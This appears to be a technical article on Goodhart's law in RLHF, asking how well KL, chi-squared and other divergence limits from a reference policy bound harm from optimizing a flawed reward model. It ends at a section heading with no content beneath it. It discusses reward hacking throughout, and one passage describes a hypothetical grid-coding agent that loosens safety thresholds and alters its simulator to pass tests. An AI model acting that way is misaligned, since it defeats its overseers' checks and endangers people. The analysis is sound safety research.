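# Does staying close to a checked distribution limit the harm from optimizing a proxy?

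## Proxies, checked behaviour and the argument from distance

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. It matters a good deal in artificial intelligence, where developers train a system to raise a number that is nearly always a proxy for what they want. For example, software tests stand in for correct software, and ratings of a chat reply stand in for its helpfulness and truth.

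One way to handle a flawed proxy is to limit how hard the system optimizes it. Developers start from behaviour they already know to be acceptable and let training move the system only a certain distance from it. A proxy that worked on familiar behaviour should also work on behaviour close to it, so the harm should be limited. Whether it is depends on how developers measure the distance and how much harm the system can do within it.

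### A chat model and its reward model

Suppose a company wants its chat model to give good answers. The *true reward* is a number that measures how well an answer meets the designers' actual goals. Nobody can compute it for millions of answers, so the company optimizes a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in. The chat model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability for each prompt. Distance is measured from the *reference policy*, usually the model before reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

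The usual source of the proxy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, drew four answers to each prompt from a language model and asked people to pick the best. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the picks, and then adjusted the language model by reinforcement learning so that its answers scored higher. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used much the same recipe for summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a model that had first learned to imitate human-written summaries. Both teams subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is still standard: a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement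 Learning* (2026) both give the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. The last term is a distance, defined below, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes it.

Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and to discourage outputs "too different from those that the reward model has seen during training". Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) put the general idea in their title, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

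The second reason concerns the data the reward model was exposed to. The *validated distribution* is the range of behaviour, with its frequencies, on which someone has checked the proxy against the true reward. In the Reddit data, the human-written summaries ran from 24 to 48 tokens (word pieces), and the reward model did well around that length. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The model was biased towards longer summaries. This bias does little harm among summaries of 30 or 40 tokens, but a policy free to write at any length could exploit it much further.

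### Extremal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail to track its goal. The argument from distance is mainly about one of them, *extremal Goodhart*, which has two forms. In both, the proxy fails because optimization reaches cases unlike those in which it tracked the goal.

In the first, the proxy is too simple for extreme cases. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a curve fitted with too few terms because the missing terms were small in the range people had observed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the true reward of an answer is $10x - x^2$, where $x$ is its length in hundreds of words, and that people have checked only answers of up to 100 words. For those answers, the proxy $10x$ overestimates the true reward by at most about a tenth. At 500 words, the proxy is 50 and the true reward peaks at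 25. At 1,000 words they are 100 and 0, and at 2,000 words they are 200 and −200. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also use answer length to illustrate this failure, and note that they had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

The second form is a change of regime, where the proxy may be exactly right throughout the observed range but the relationship changes at some boundary. An anemometer may read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. Wind speed also rises with height differently above the top of the atmospheric boundary layer than below it, so a perfect fit at low altitude does not help predict wind speed higher up.

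Of the remaining types, regressional Goodhart occurs with any noisy measure, because the highest scores are partly due to luck and so overstate how well those cases meet the goal. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal, as when a teacher alters the marks instead of teaching. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with its own goals manipulates the proxy.

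Regressional error is unavoidable but comparatively mild. Gao and colleagues showed that if quality and noise are independent and both normally distributed, a higher proxy reward still means a higher true reward on average, though the gain is smaller than it appears. True reward must have another reason to fall while the proxy climbs, and in their experiments they attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that this failure can come with little or no warning. The proxy may look fine under weak optimization, so good results from a cautious trial are poor evidence about what stronger optimization will do.

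No finite amount of checking can rule out a proxy that is disastrous when fully optimized, according to Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and so four settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains collide, at 0. A proxy can match the first three values but give the collision 1.0, so an agent that fully optimizes it crashes the trains. Their general theorem covers a world with continuous states and a test that samples those states at random. However strict the test, some proxy passes it but drives true value to its minimum under unlimited optimization. The proof constructs such a proxy by taking the true values and adding a spike at the worst state, thin enough that the sampling almost always misses it.

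The theorem proves only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say that the one they construct is not natural and that they have no estimate of how often training would produce one. The theorem also concerns the limit of unlimited optimizing power. With no optimization, the distribution of outcomes does not change. The argument from distance is about the wide range of cases between these two extremes.

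### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average log-ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, with the average taken under the new policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Say the reference model gives a padded, overlong answer to some prompt 1% of the time and an ordinary answer 99% of the time, and training raises the padded share to 10%. The divergence is then

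$$0.10\,\ln\frac{0.10}{0.01} + 0.90\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.99} \approx 0.230 - 0.086 = 0.144 \text{ nats.}$$

If the new policy padded half its answers, it would be about 1.61 nats away, and if it padded all of them, it would be $\ln 100$, or about 4.61, nats away. The distance also depends on the order of the two policies, and exchanging them would change the earlier figure of 0.144 to about 0.071.

The log-ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, and training code commonly uses this sum to estimate the penalty. For an agent that acts over many steps, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines the quantity as an average over the states that the new policy reaches.

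A *KL budget* is the largest divergence that developers allow or that training reaches. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats on one task and 10 on another, for passages of 24 tokens. Ten nats allows a large change in behaviour, since a policy could stay within that budget even if all its outputs came from a set that the reference produces only once in 22,000 tries.

### The argument in five premises

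The case for a ceiling on harm needs all of the following.

1. The proxy tracks the true reward on the validated distribution.
2. The reference policy behaves as that distribution does.
3. The control in use keeps the optimized policy within a stated distance of the reference policy.
4. A policy within that distance gives little probability to outcomes where the proxy fails.
5. Those outcomes cost a bounded amount.

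If the proxy seldom fails on checked behaviour, and the reference policy behaves like checked behaviour, then the reference policy seldom produces a failure. Limiting the optimized policy's distance from the reference policy is supposed to keep failures rare after optimization too. If the optimized policy produces a failure with probability $\delta$, and each failure causes a loss of at most $L$, then the average loss from failures is at most $\delta L$. With $\delta$ at one in a thousand and $L$ equal to the value of a hundred good answers, the bound is a tenth of a good answer per reply, which a company might well accept. If $L$ is instead the value of a million good answers, the bound is a thousand good answers per reply, which is too high to be reassuring.

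Each premise is stronger than it looks. To say that a proxy "tracks" the true reward is to make a claim about averages. Demski and Garrabrant, for instance, describe a "trusted" distribution as one on which the average error stays below some threshold, which does not determine the error at any single point. People also check a proxy against human judgments, which are themselves a proxy for the true reward. In Ziegler and colleagues' work on summarization, for example, the model trained with reinforcement learning copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, yet labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The team suspected that labellers were checking for copying because it was a quick way to check accuracy. A reward model could match such labellers perfectly on the validated distribution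 and still fail to reward what the designers wanted there.

The reference policy can match the validated distribution closely by construction. In the simplest version of Ziegler and colleagues' method, people judge samples from the model that later serves as the reference. Stiennon and colleagues instead used summaries from several sources, including earlier policies and human writers, so the match was looser. It loosens further when the public submits prompts that nobody sampled. Cohen and colleagues raise a further doubt about reference policies that only predict what a trusted agent would do.

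Developers may keep a policy close to the checked distribution with a KL penalty, a limit on training steps or a limit on how many candidate answers the system draws and ranks. These do not all set a hard limit on distance. Under a KL penalty, the policy will move further away as long as the extra proxy reward outweighs the added penalty.

Practitioners often assume that a policy close to the starting policy stays where the proxy works. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) states that this closeness "ensures that the samples scored by the RM [reward model] are in-distribution". The experiments in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) are evidence against such a guarantee. Policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty overoptimized, with proxy reward rising while true reward fell. Policies kept within the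 region covered by the reward model's data avoided this, even at larger KL divergences. The researchers concluded that the region within a given distance and the region where the proxy is valid do not coincide. Depending on its direction, a short move can leave the valid region and a long one can stay inside it. Closeness is therefore at best indirect evidence that the proxy still holds, and a bound has to quantify how much protection closeness gives.

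The premise that harm is bounded is easy to write down, since a theorist can put true reward on a finite scale, as Cross and colleagues do by using 0 to 1 for their continuous worlds. But the bottom of a finite scale may still stand for the worst thing that could happen to anyone. The premise has to limit the worst case enough that its harm, multiplied by the probability of failure, is tolerable.

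### The dispute over catastrophe

Researchers disagree about whether optimizing an imperfect objective leads to disaster or only to the minor failures found in most lists of examples. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defends a version of the first view for fixed objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. In one example, a coding agent for an electricity grid is rewarded for few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could patch that fault once they saw it, but there are too many others to list in advance. Under the paper's conditions, a proxy would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about the true reward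 to stay safe when optimized by a sufficiently capable agent.

The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem. In it, an agent is penalized for KL divergence from a baseline, which consists of the best policies available without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. If there is some chance that these baseline policies differ in true value, even a proxy with very little information can beat the baseline at some strength of optimization. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and strength exist, but it doesn't show how a designer would find them. Marklund and colleagues name two practical versions of the restraint, keeping a policy near a base policy and stopping training early.

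In both this work and that of Cross and colleagues, catastrophe comes from carrying optimization to its end. If the five premises hold, training need not go that far, and strong optimization of a flawed proxy need not end in disaster. Designers could then use imperfect reward models, and the hard problem would be setting a limit and keeping to it, a much more modest task than specifying human values without error. But as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, much of the promise of very capable systems is that they could do things people do not know how to do, and a tight limit rules out some of those things too.

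The main objection is that a capable optimizer may need to change only a few actions to do great damage, and those changes may barely affect a measure of distance over behaviour as a whole. Gao and colleagues similarly wrote that very small, well-aimed changes to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

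## What different measures of distance guarantee

The fourth premise is that a policy close to the reference policy seldom reaches outcomes where the proxy fails. Whether this holds depends on the measure of distance. For rare disasters, the upper bounds on probability from the common measures differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster in one answer out of a million, and each disaster does enough harm to cancel the value of 100,000 good answers. The average harm per answer from disasters is then a tenth of the value of a good one. Let $p$ be the reference policy's probability of disaster and, as before, let $\delta$ be the optimized policy's and $L$ the harm from one disaster.

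### Total variation

The simplest measure is *total variation*, which *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2018) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

$$V = \max_A |\pi(A) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)|$$

Disaster is one such event, so $\delta \le p + V$. For a loss $\ell$ that lies between 0 and $L$, the average can rise only through outcomes that gain probability, and the total gain is $V$:

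$$\mathbb{E}_\pi \ell - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\ell = \sum_y (\pi(y) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))\,\ell(y) \le L V$$

With $V = 0.1$, the probability of the disaster can rise from one in a million to just over 10%, and the average loss per reply can rise by the value of 10,000 good answers. The disaster's original probability makes almost no difference when it is this small, since a policy could cause the disaster a tenth of the time even if the reference policy never did.

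Total variation gives the weakest protection because moving a small amount of probability counts the same wherever it goes. Cohen and colleagues proved that if an agent maximizes a proxy under a limit on total variation, the only actions that gain probability are those that are optimal for the proxy. This is true even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of a trusted one.

The same weakness turns up in differential privacy, a way of releasing statistics that reveal little about any one person. One common version limits how much a person's data can multiply the probability of any result, but adds a small allowance of probability. Mironov (2017) points out in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that this allowance permits a complete breach of privacy with that probability. A limit on total variation consists entirely of such an allowance. To keep the probability of the disaster below two in a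 million, developers would need a limit of about one in a million, which would prevent the probability of any kind of behaviour from rising by more than one in a million.

### KL divergence and the two-outcome calculation

KL divergence depends on ratios of probabilities, so moving probability to a rare outcome costs more than moving it to a common one. To find the largest $\delta$ within a KL budget of $K$ nats, sort all answers into two groups, disaster and no disaster. Merging outcomes in this way never increases the divergence, a property called the data processing inequality, which *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves for a whole family of divergences. Any policy within the budget must therefore satisfy

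$$\delta \ln\frac{\delta}{p} + (1-\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{1-p} \le K$$

The left side is zero at $\delta = p$ and climbs steadily to $\ln(1/p)$ at $\delta = 1$, so for any smaller budget exactly one value of $\delta$ above $p$ uses it up. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) solves the same equation to find a worst case within a KL limit. For $p$ at one in a million and a budget of 1 nat, the solution is about 0.0951:

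$$0.0951\,\ln(95{,}100) + 0.9049\,\ln(0.9049) \approx 1.090 - 0.090 = 1.000$$

So the probability of disaster can rise to about 9.5%, and the average harm per reply to the equivalent of about 9,500 good answers. A policy can reach this limit, but only by multiplying the probability of every disastrous answer by about 95,100 and the probability of every other answer by about 0.905.

The ceiling is so high because the cost of a ratio is only its logarithm. Even at a ratio of 95,100, a percentage point of disaster costs only about 0.115 nats. A cruder formula shows the pattern. The terms that do not involve $p$ can lower the left side by at most $\ln 2$, so

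$$\delta \le \frac{K + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

which gives 12% here. The reference policy's rate of disaster enters only through its logarithm, so making the disaster rarer does little good. If it were a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, the exact ceiling would fall only from 9.5% to 5.9%.

Larger KL budgets give almost no protection. At the 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster could rise to 48% and 76%. Above 13.8 nats, which is $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, the disaster could become certain. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) reaches the same cutoff when bounding how wrong an approximate model's estimate of a rare failure could be. Its upper bound becomes trivial once the KL divergence exceeds $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the failure probability under the approximate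 model.

To keep the probability of the disaster below 1%, the budget must be no more than about 0.08 nats. To keep it below one in a thousand, the budget must be no more than about 0.006 nats. Keeping it below two in a million requires a budget of less than half a millionth of a nat, which allows almost no improvement.

KL divergence works well for common events but less well for rare ones. With a budget of 0.01 nats, the probability of an event with even odds can rise to about 57%, while that of a one-in-a-million event can rise to about 0.16%, roughly 1,570 times its old value. Dupuis and colleagues make the same distinction, using KL divergence for typical quantities and other divergences for rare events.

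### Average losses under a KL budget

Not every loss is all or nothing. To bound the average of a quantity that varies from answer to answer, take any function $f$ of the answer and define a third policy, $\pi_f$, by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{f}$ and dividing by the total, $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{f}$. KL divergence is never negative, so

$$0 \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi f + \ln Z$$

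Rearranging gives the *entropy inequality*:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi f \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{f}$$

It is most useful for quantities whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution, or rarer. A quantity $X$ with mean $\mu$ under the reference policy is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter $\sigma$ if $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{t(X-\mu)} \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every $t$. Setting $f = t(X-\mu)$ for a positive $t$ and dividing by $t$ gives

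$$\mathbb{E}_\pi X - \mu \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where the two terms are equal and sum to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This proof comes from *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which uses it as part of a scaling law for true reward.

The average can therefore move by at most 1.41σ at 1 nat and 4.47σ at 10 nats. The limit applies to improvement as well as harm. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, stresses that no training algorithm can exceed it. For somewhat fatter (sub-gamma) tails, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to $K$.

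*Pinsker's inequality* follows as a special case. A quantity confined to an interval of length $L$ is always sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = L/2$, a fact known as Hoeffding's lemma, so its average can move by at most $L\sqrt{K/2}$. For the probability of an event, which is the average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1, the limit is

$$V \le \sqrt{K/2}$$

The constant cannot be improved in general. *Lower bounds for the minimax risk using f-divergences and applications* (2010) gives the inequality in the equivalent form $K \ge 2V^2$. But the bound is loose for rare disasters. At 1 nat it allows a shift of 0.707, or 70,700 good answers per reply in the example, compared with 9,500 from the exact calculation. At 2 nats or more, it allows a shift of any size.

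Taking σ to be the standard deviation is an easy mistake with the sub-Gaussian bound, and it can make the ceiling far too low. In an example where an answer scores 1 if it is a disaster and 0 if not, the score might have a standard deviation of 0.001 under the reference policy. Using 0.001 as σ gives a ceiling of about 0.14% at 1 nat, but a policy can reach 9.5%. The smallest σ that satisfies the definition is about 0.19, which gives a valid but loose ceiling of 27%. A developer who measured the spread of losses on ordinary samples would probably see no disasters and choose a σ that is much too small.

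Some quantities have no valid σ. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that if a reward is heavy-tailed, even a tiny KL budget allows an arbitrarily large average reward.

### Chi-squared divergence

*Chi-squared divergence* penalizes large ratios much more heavily:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{(\pi(y) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

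Its bound on averages needs only the ordinary standard deviation $s$ of $X$ under the reference policy. Write the shift as an average under the reference policy and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the root mean squares of its factors:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi X - \mu = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} - 1\right)(X-\mu)\right] \le s\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

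For a disaster, $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so $\delta \le p + \sqrt{p(1-p)\,\chi^2}$. A policy that only rescales the probabilities of the two groups of answers, disastrous and not, reaches this bound exactly.

A chi-squared limit of $e - 1$, or about 1.72, is comparable to a KL budget of 1 nat because it also keeps the policy within 1 nat. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, so $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ is at least the KL divergence. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* (2015) states this as $\chi^2 \ge e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}} - 1$. Under this chi-squared limit, the probability of the disaster can rise to 0.13%, or 1,300 in a million, for an average loss per reply equal to the value of about 131 good answers. That is about 70 times lower than the KL ceiling but still far from harmless.

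*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains the difference between KL and chi-squared divergence using the log-ratio of the two probabilities. As the log-ratio grows, the KL penalty rises linearly and the chi-squared penalty rises exponentially. The policy that reached 9.5% has a KL divergence of exactly 1 nat from the reference policy, but a chi-squared divergence of about 9,050. The paper's lower bound on true reward uses the same two quantities, a standard deviation and the square root of a chi-squared divergence.

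### Maximum ratio

The strictest of the four limits is on the *maximum ratio*, the largest factor $M$ by which the new policy raises the probability of any outcome. If no outcome becomes more than $M$ times as likely, then no group of outcomes does either, so $\delta \le Mp$. For any loss that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi \ell = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\ell(y) \le M\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\ell$$

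With a maximum ratio of $e$, the probability of the disaster rises to at most 2.7 in a million, and the average loss from it rises from 0.1 to at most 0.27 good answers per reply. The bound on average loss does not contain $L$, so it holds without assuming that the loss from each failure is bounded. If the reference policy's average loss is tolerable, a few times that loss may be tolerable too, however bad the worst single outcome would be. Someone still has to know the reference policy's average loss, though, and a few very rare and very harmful outcomes could make up most of it.

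Three of these measures belong to one family. The *Rényi divergence* of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

As Zhang and colleagues set out, it approaches KL divergence as the order falls to 1, equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ at order 2, approaches the logarithm of the maximum ratio as the order grows without limit, and never decreases along the way. Mironov gives a bound that covers every order above 1:

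$$\delta \le \left(e^{D_\alpha}\,p\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

The proof uses Hölder's inequality, of which Cauchy–Schwarz is the case $\alpha = 2$. The exponent on $p$ is close to zero near order 1, so the ceiling hardly depends on how rare the event is. As the order grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the ceiling becomes nearly proportional to $p$. At order 10 and 1 nat, the ceiling on the disaster's probability is about 10 in a million.

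The table below applies the limits to the example. The last three limits are nested, so every policy within the maximum ratio also meets the chi-squared limit, and every policy that meets the chi-squared limit is within the KL budget. The last column shows how much each limit would let a policy increase the frequency of a desirable behaviour that the reference policy shows 10% of the time.

| Limit | Disaster at 1 in a million: ceiling | Disaster at 1 in a billion: ceiling | Good behaviour at 10%: ceiling |
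|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.1 | 100,000 in a million | 100,000 in a million | 20% |
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 95,000 in a million | 59,000 in a million | 69% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1.72 | 1,300 in a million | 41 in a million | 49% |
| Maximum ratio of 2.72 | 2.7 in a million | 0.0027 in a million | 27% |

A stricter measure also limits improvement. Going from the KL budget to the maximum ratio lowers the ceiling on the disaster by a factor of about 35,000 and the ceiling on the good behaviour by a factor of about 2.5. This is a good trade if the behaviour developers want is already fairly common in the reference policy, but a bad one if that behaviour is as rare as the disaster, because none of these measures distinguishes good behaviour from bad.

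### The direction of KL divergence

All the KL figures so far put the optimized policy first, as the usual penalty does. Reversing the order takes the average under the reference policy, which almost never causes the disaster, so the disaster gets almost no weight. When the disaster is very rare under the reference policy, the reversed divergence is close to $-\ln(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the disaster rate under the optimized policy, and a budget of 1 nat allows a rate of about 63%. This ceiling is the same even if the reference policy never causes the disaster.

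KL divergence, taken in the usual order, is infinite if a policy gives any probability to an outcome that the reference policy never produces. Outcomes that are impossible under the reference policy therefore stay impossible under any policy at a finite divergence from it, which is the reason Cohen and colleagues give for preferring KL divergence to total variation. But a language model gives almost every string of text some probability, so in practice the protection depends on how small those probabilities are.

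Mroueh also derives a version of the sub-Gaussian bound for the reversed order, which uses the spread of rewards under the optimized policy instead of the reference policy. This version is harder to rely on in advance because training changes the optimized policy's tails, whereas developers can sample the reference policy before training starts.

KL distances also cannot be chained. Cohen and colleagues show that two policies can each be very close to a third and infinitely far from each other. Suppose a trusted person never causes the disaster, while both the reference policy and the optimized policy cause it once in a million answers. The optimized policy is at distance zero from the reference policy, and the person is about a millionth of a nat from the reference policy, but the optimized policy is infinitely far from the person. So a small KL budget does not guarantee that the optimized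 policy is close to trusted behaviour, even if the reference policy is.

### The reference policy's own rate of harm

All these bounds start from $p$ or from the reference policy's average loss. None guarantees that the optimized policy is safer than the reference policy. If the reference policy fails often, an optimized policy at distance zero can too. The risk of at least one disaster also grows with the number of answers. Over a million independent answers, the reference policy in the example has a 63% chance of causing at least one. With a maximum ratio of $e$, that chance could rise to 93%.

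Someone also has to estimate $p$. Mironov notes that under privacy guarantees based on Rényi divergence, people must estimate the baseline risk before they can decide whether an increase is tolerable. In his example, a limit of 0.1 nats at order 10 lets an event's probability rise by a factor of at most 1.17 if it starts at one half, but by a factor of up to 4.36 if it starts at one in a million.

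It takes about three million sampled answers with no disasters to conclude, at 95% confidence, that $p$ is below one in a million. With 10,000 such answers, developers can conclude only that $p$ is below about 3 in 10,000. If that is all they know, a KL limit of 1 nat could allow disasters in 18% of answers, and a maximum ratio of $e$ could allow them in about 8 in 10,000.

### The worst case and what an optimizer does

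The 9.5% figure is for a policy that uses all of its allowed distance from the checked distribution to make the disaster more likely. An optimizer uses that distance to raise the proxy reward, and it makes the disaster more likely only if doing so raises that reward.

Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer 10% of the time, and the disaster still happens once in a million answers. The proxy reward is 1 for excellent answers and 0 for ordinary ones. Now take the policy with the highest average proxy reward within 1 nat of the reference. If the disaster also gets 0, its probability falls to about 0.35 in a million, because excellent answers become more likely and all others become less likely. If the proxy wrongly gives the disaster 1, the same as an excellent answer, its probability rises to 6.9 in a million, by the same factor as that of excellent answers. At a proxy reward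 of 4, the disaster makes up about 2.1% of answers, and at 10 about 8.7%, close to the highest probability possible within 1 nat.

With the same reference policy and budget, the outcome can range from an improvement in safety to nearly the worst case, depending on how badly the proxy overrates one very rare kind of answer. Checks on ordinary behaviour are unlikely to reveal that error. The worst-case bound is useful because it holds regardless of the error, but under a KL budget it is too weak to be reassuring about a rare disaster. A maximum ratio of $e$ keeps the probability of the disaster at or below 2.7 in a million, even if the proxy gives it a reward of 10 or 10,000. However, it also limits excellent answers to 27%, compared with 69% under the KL budget.

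## KL-regularized policies as reweightings of the reference policy

The bounds so far apply to every policy within a given distance of the reference policy. The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective also has an exact formula. If the proxy reward is bounded, this formula limits the maximum ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, which is a stronger guarantee than a limit on KL divergence. But the guarantee holds only for that optimal policy, and trained models can end up some distance from it.

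### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt. To get the optimal policy, multiply each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the policy $\pi_f$ from the proof of the entropy inequality, with $f = r/\beta$. Multiplying the identity in that proof by $\beta$ and rearranging it gives, for any policy $\pi$,

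$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\, r - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximizer. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole run of states and actions.

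The formula is easiest to read as a rule about odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If answer $a$ has a proxy reward $\beta$ higher than answer $b$, the odds of $a$ relative to $b$ are about 2.72 times what they were under the reference policy. If the reward is $10\beta$ higher, the odds are about 22,000 times what they were. If the two rewards are equal, the odds don't change.

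Mroueh notes that a hard cap on KL divergence leads to the same kind of policy, except that $\beta$ takes whatever value makes the divergence equal the cap. The cap applies to the average over prompts, so the policy can move far from the reference policy on a few of them. For example, the divergence averages 0.1 nats if it is 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest.

For tasks with several steps, *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula at each step. It replaces $r$ with the action's expected total reward from that step on, minus the penalties at later steps.

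### Limits on single outputs

If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, the KL-penalized optimum does too, as does any policy within a finite KL budget. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy also gives some probability to every action that the reference policy might take. With finite rewards, a KL-penalized optimum can therefore make a harmful answer that the reference policy might give very rare, but can't eliminate it.

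Probabilities of exactly zero hardly matter for language models, though. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that the softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, never produces a zero, so zeros arise only if the sampling procedure discards unlikely tokens.

The more useful limit concerns how far a probability can rise. Suppose every proxy reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Since $Z$ is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$, it is at least $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$, and so

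$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z} \le e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta}$$

This caps the maximum ratio, the strictest of the limits compared earlier.

The cap depends on $\beta$ relative to the range of the reward, and it equals $e$ when $\beta$ equals that range. Suppose good answers make up 10% of the reference policy's output and score 1, while all others score 0. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives good answers only 23% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the cap is about 22,000, so a disaster that the reference policy causes once in a million answers could occur in up to 2.2% of the optimal policy's answers. With $\beta = 0.05$, the cap is about 485 million, too large to put any limit on how often that disaster occurs.

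There is no cap if the reward is unbounded, and Mroueh notes that most reward models are unbounded because their last layer can output any number. A model can write only finitely many answers of a given length, so some answer must have the highest score, but nobody knows what that score is. Developers could restore the cap by clipping the scores to a fixed range.

### A three-output example

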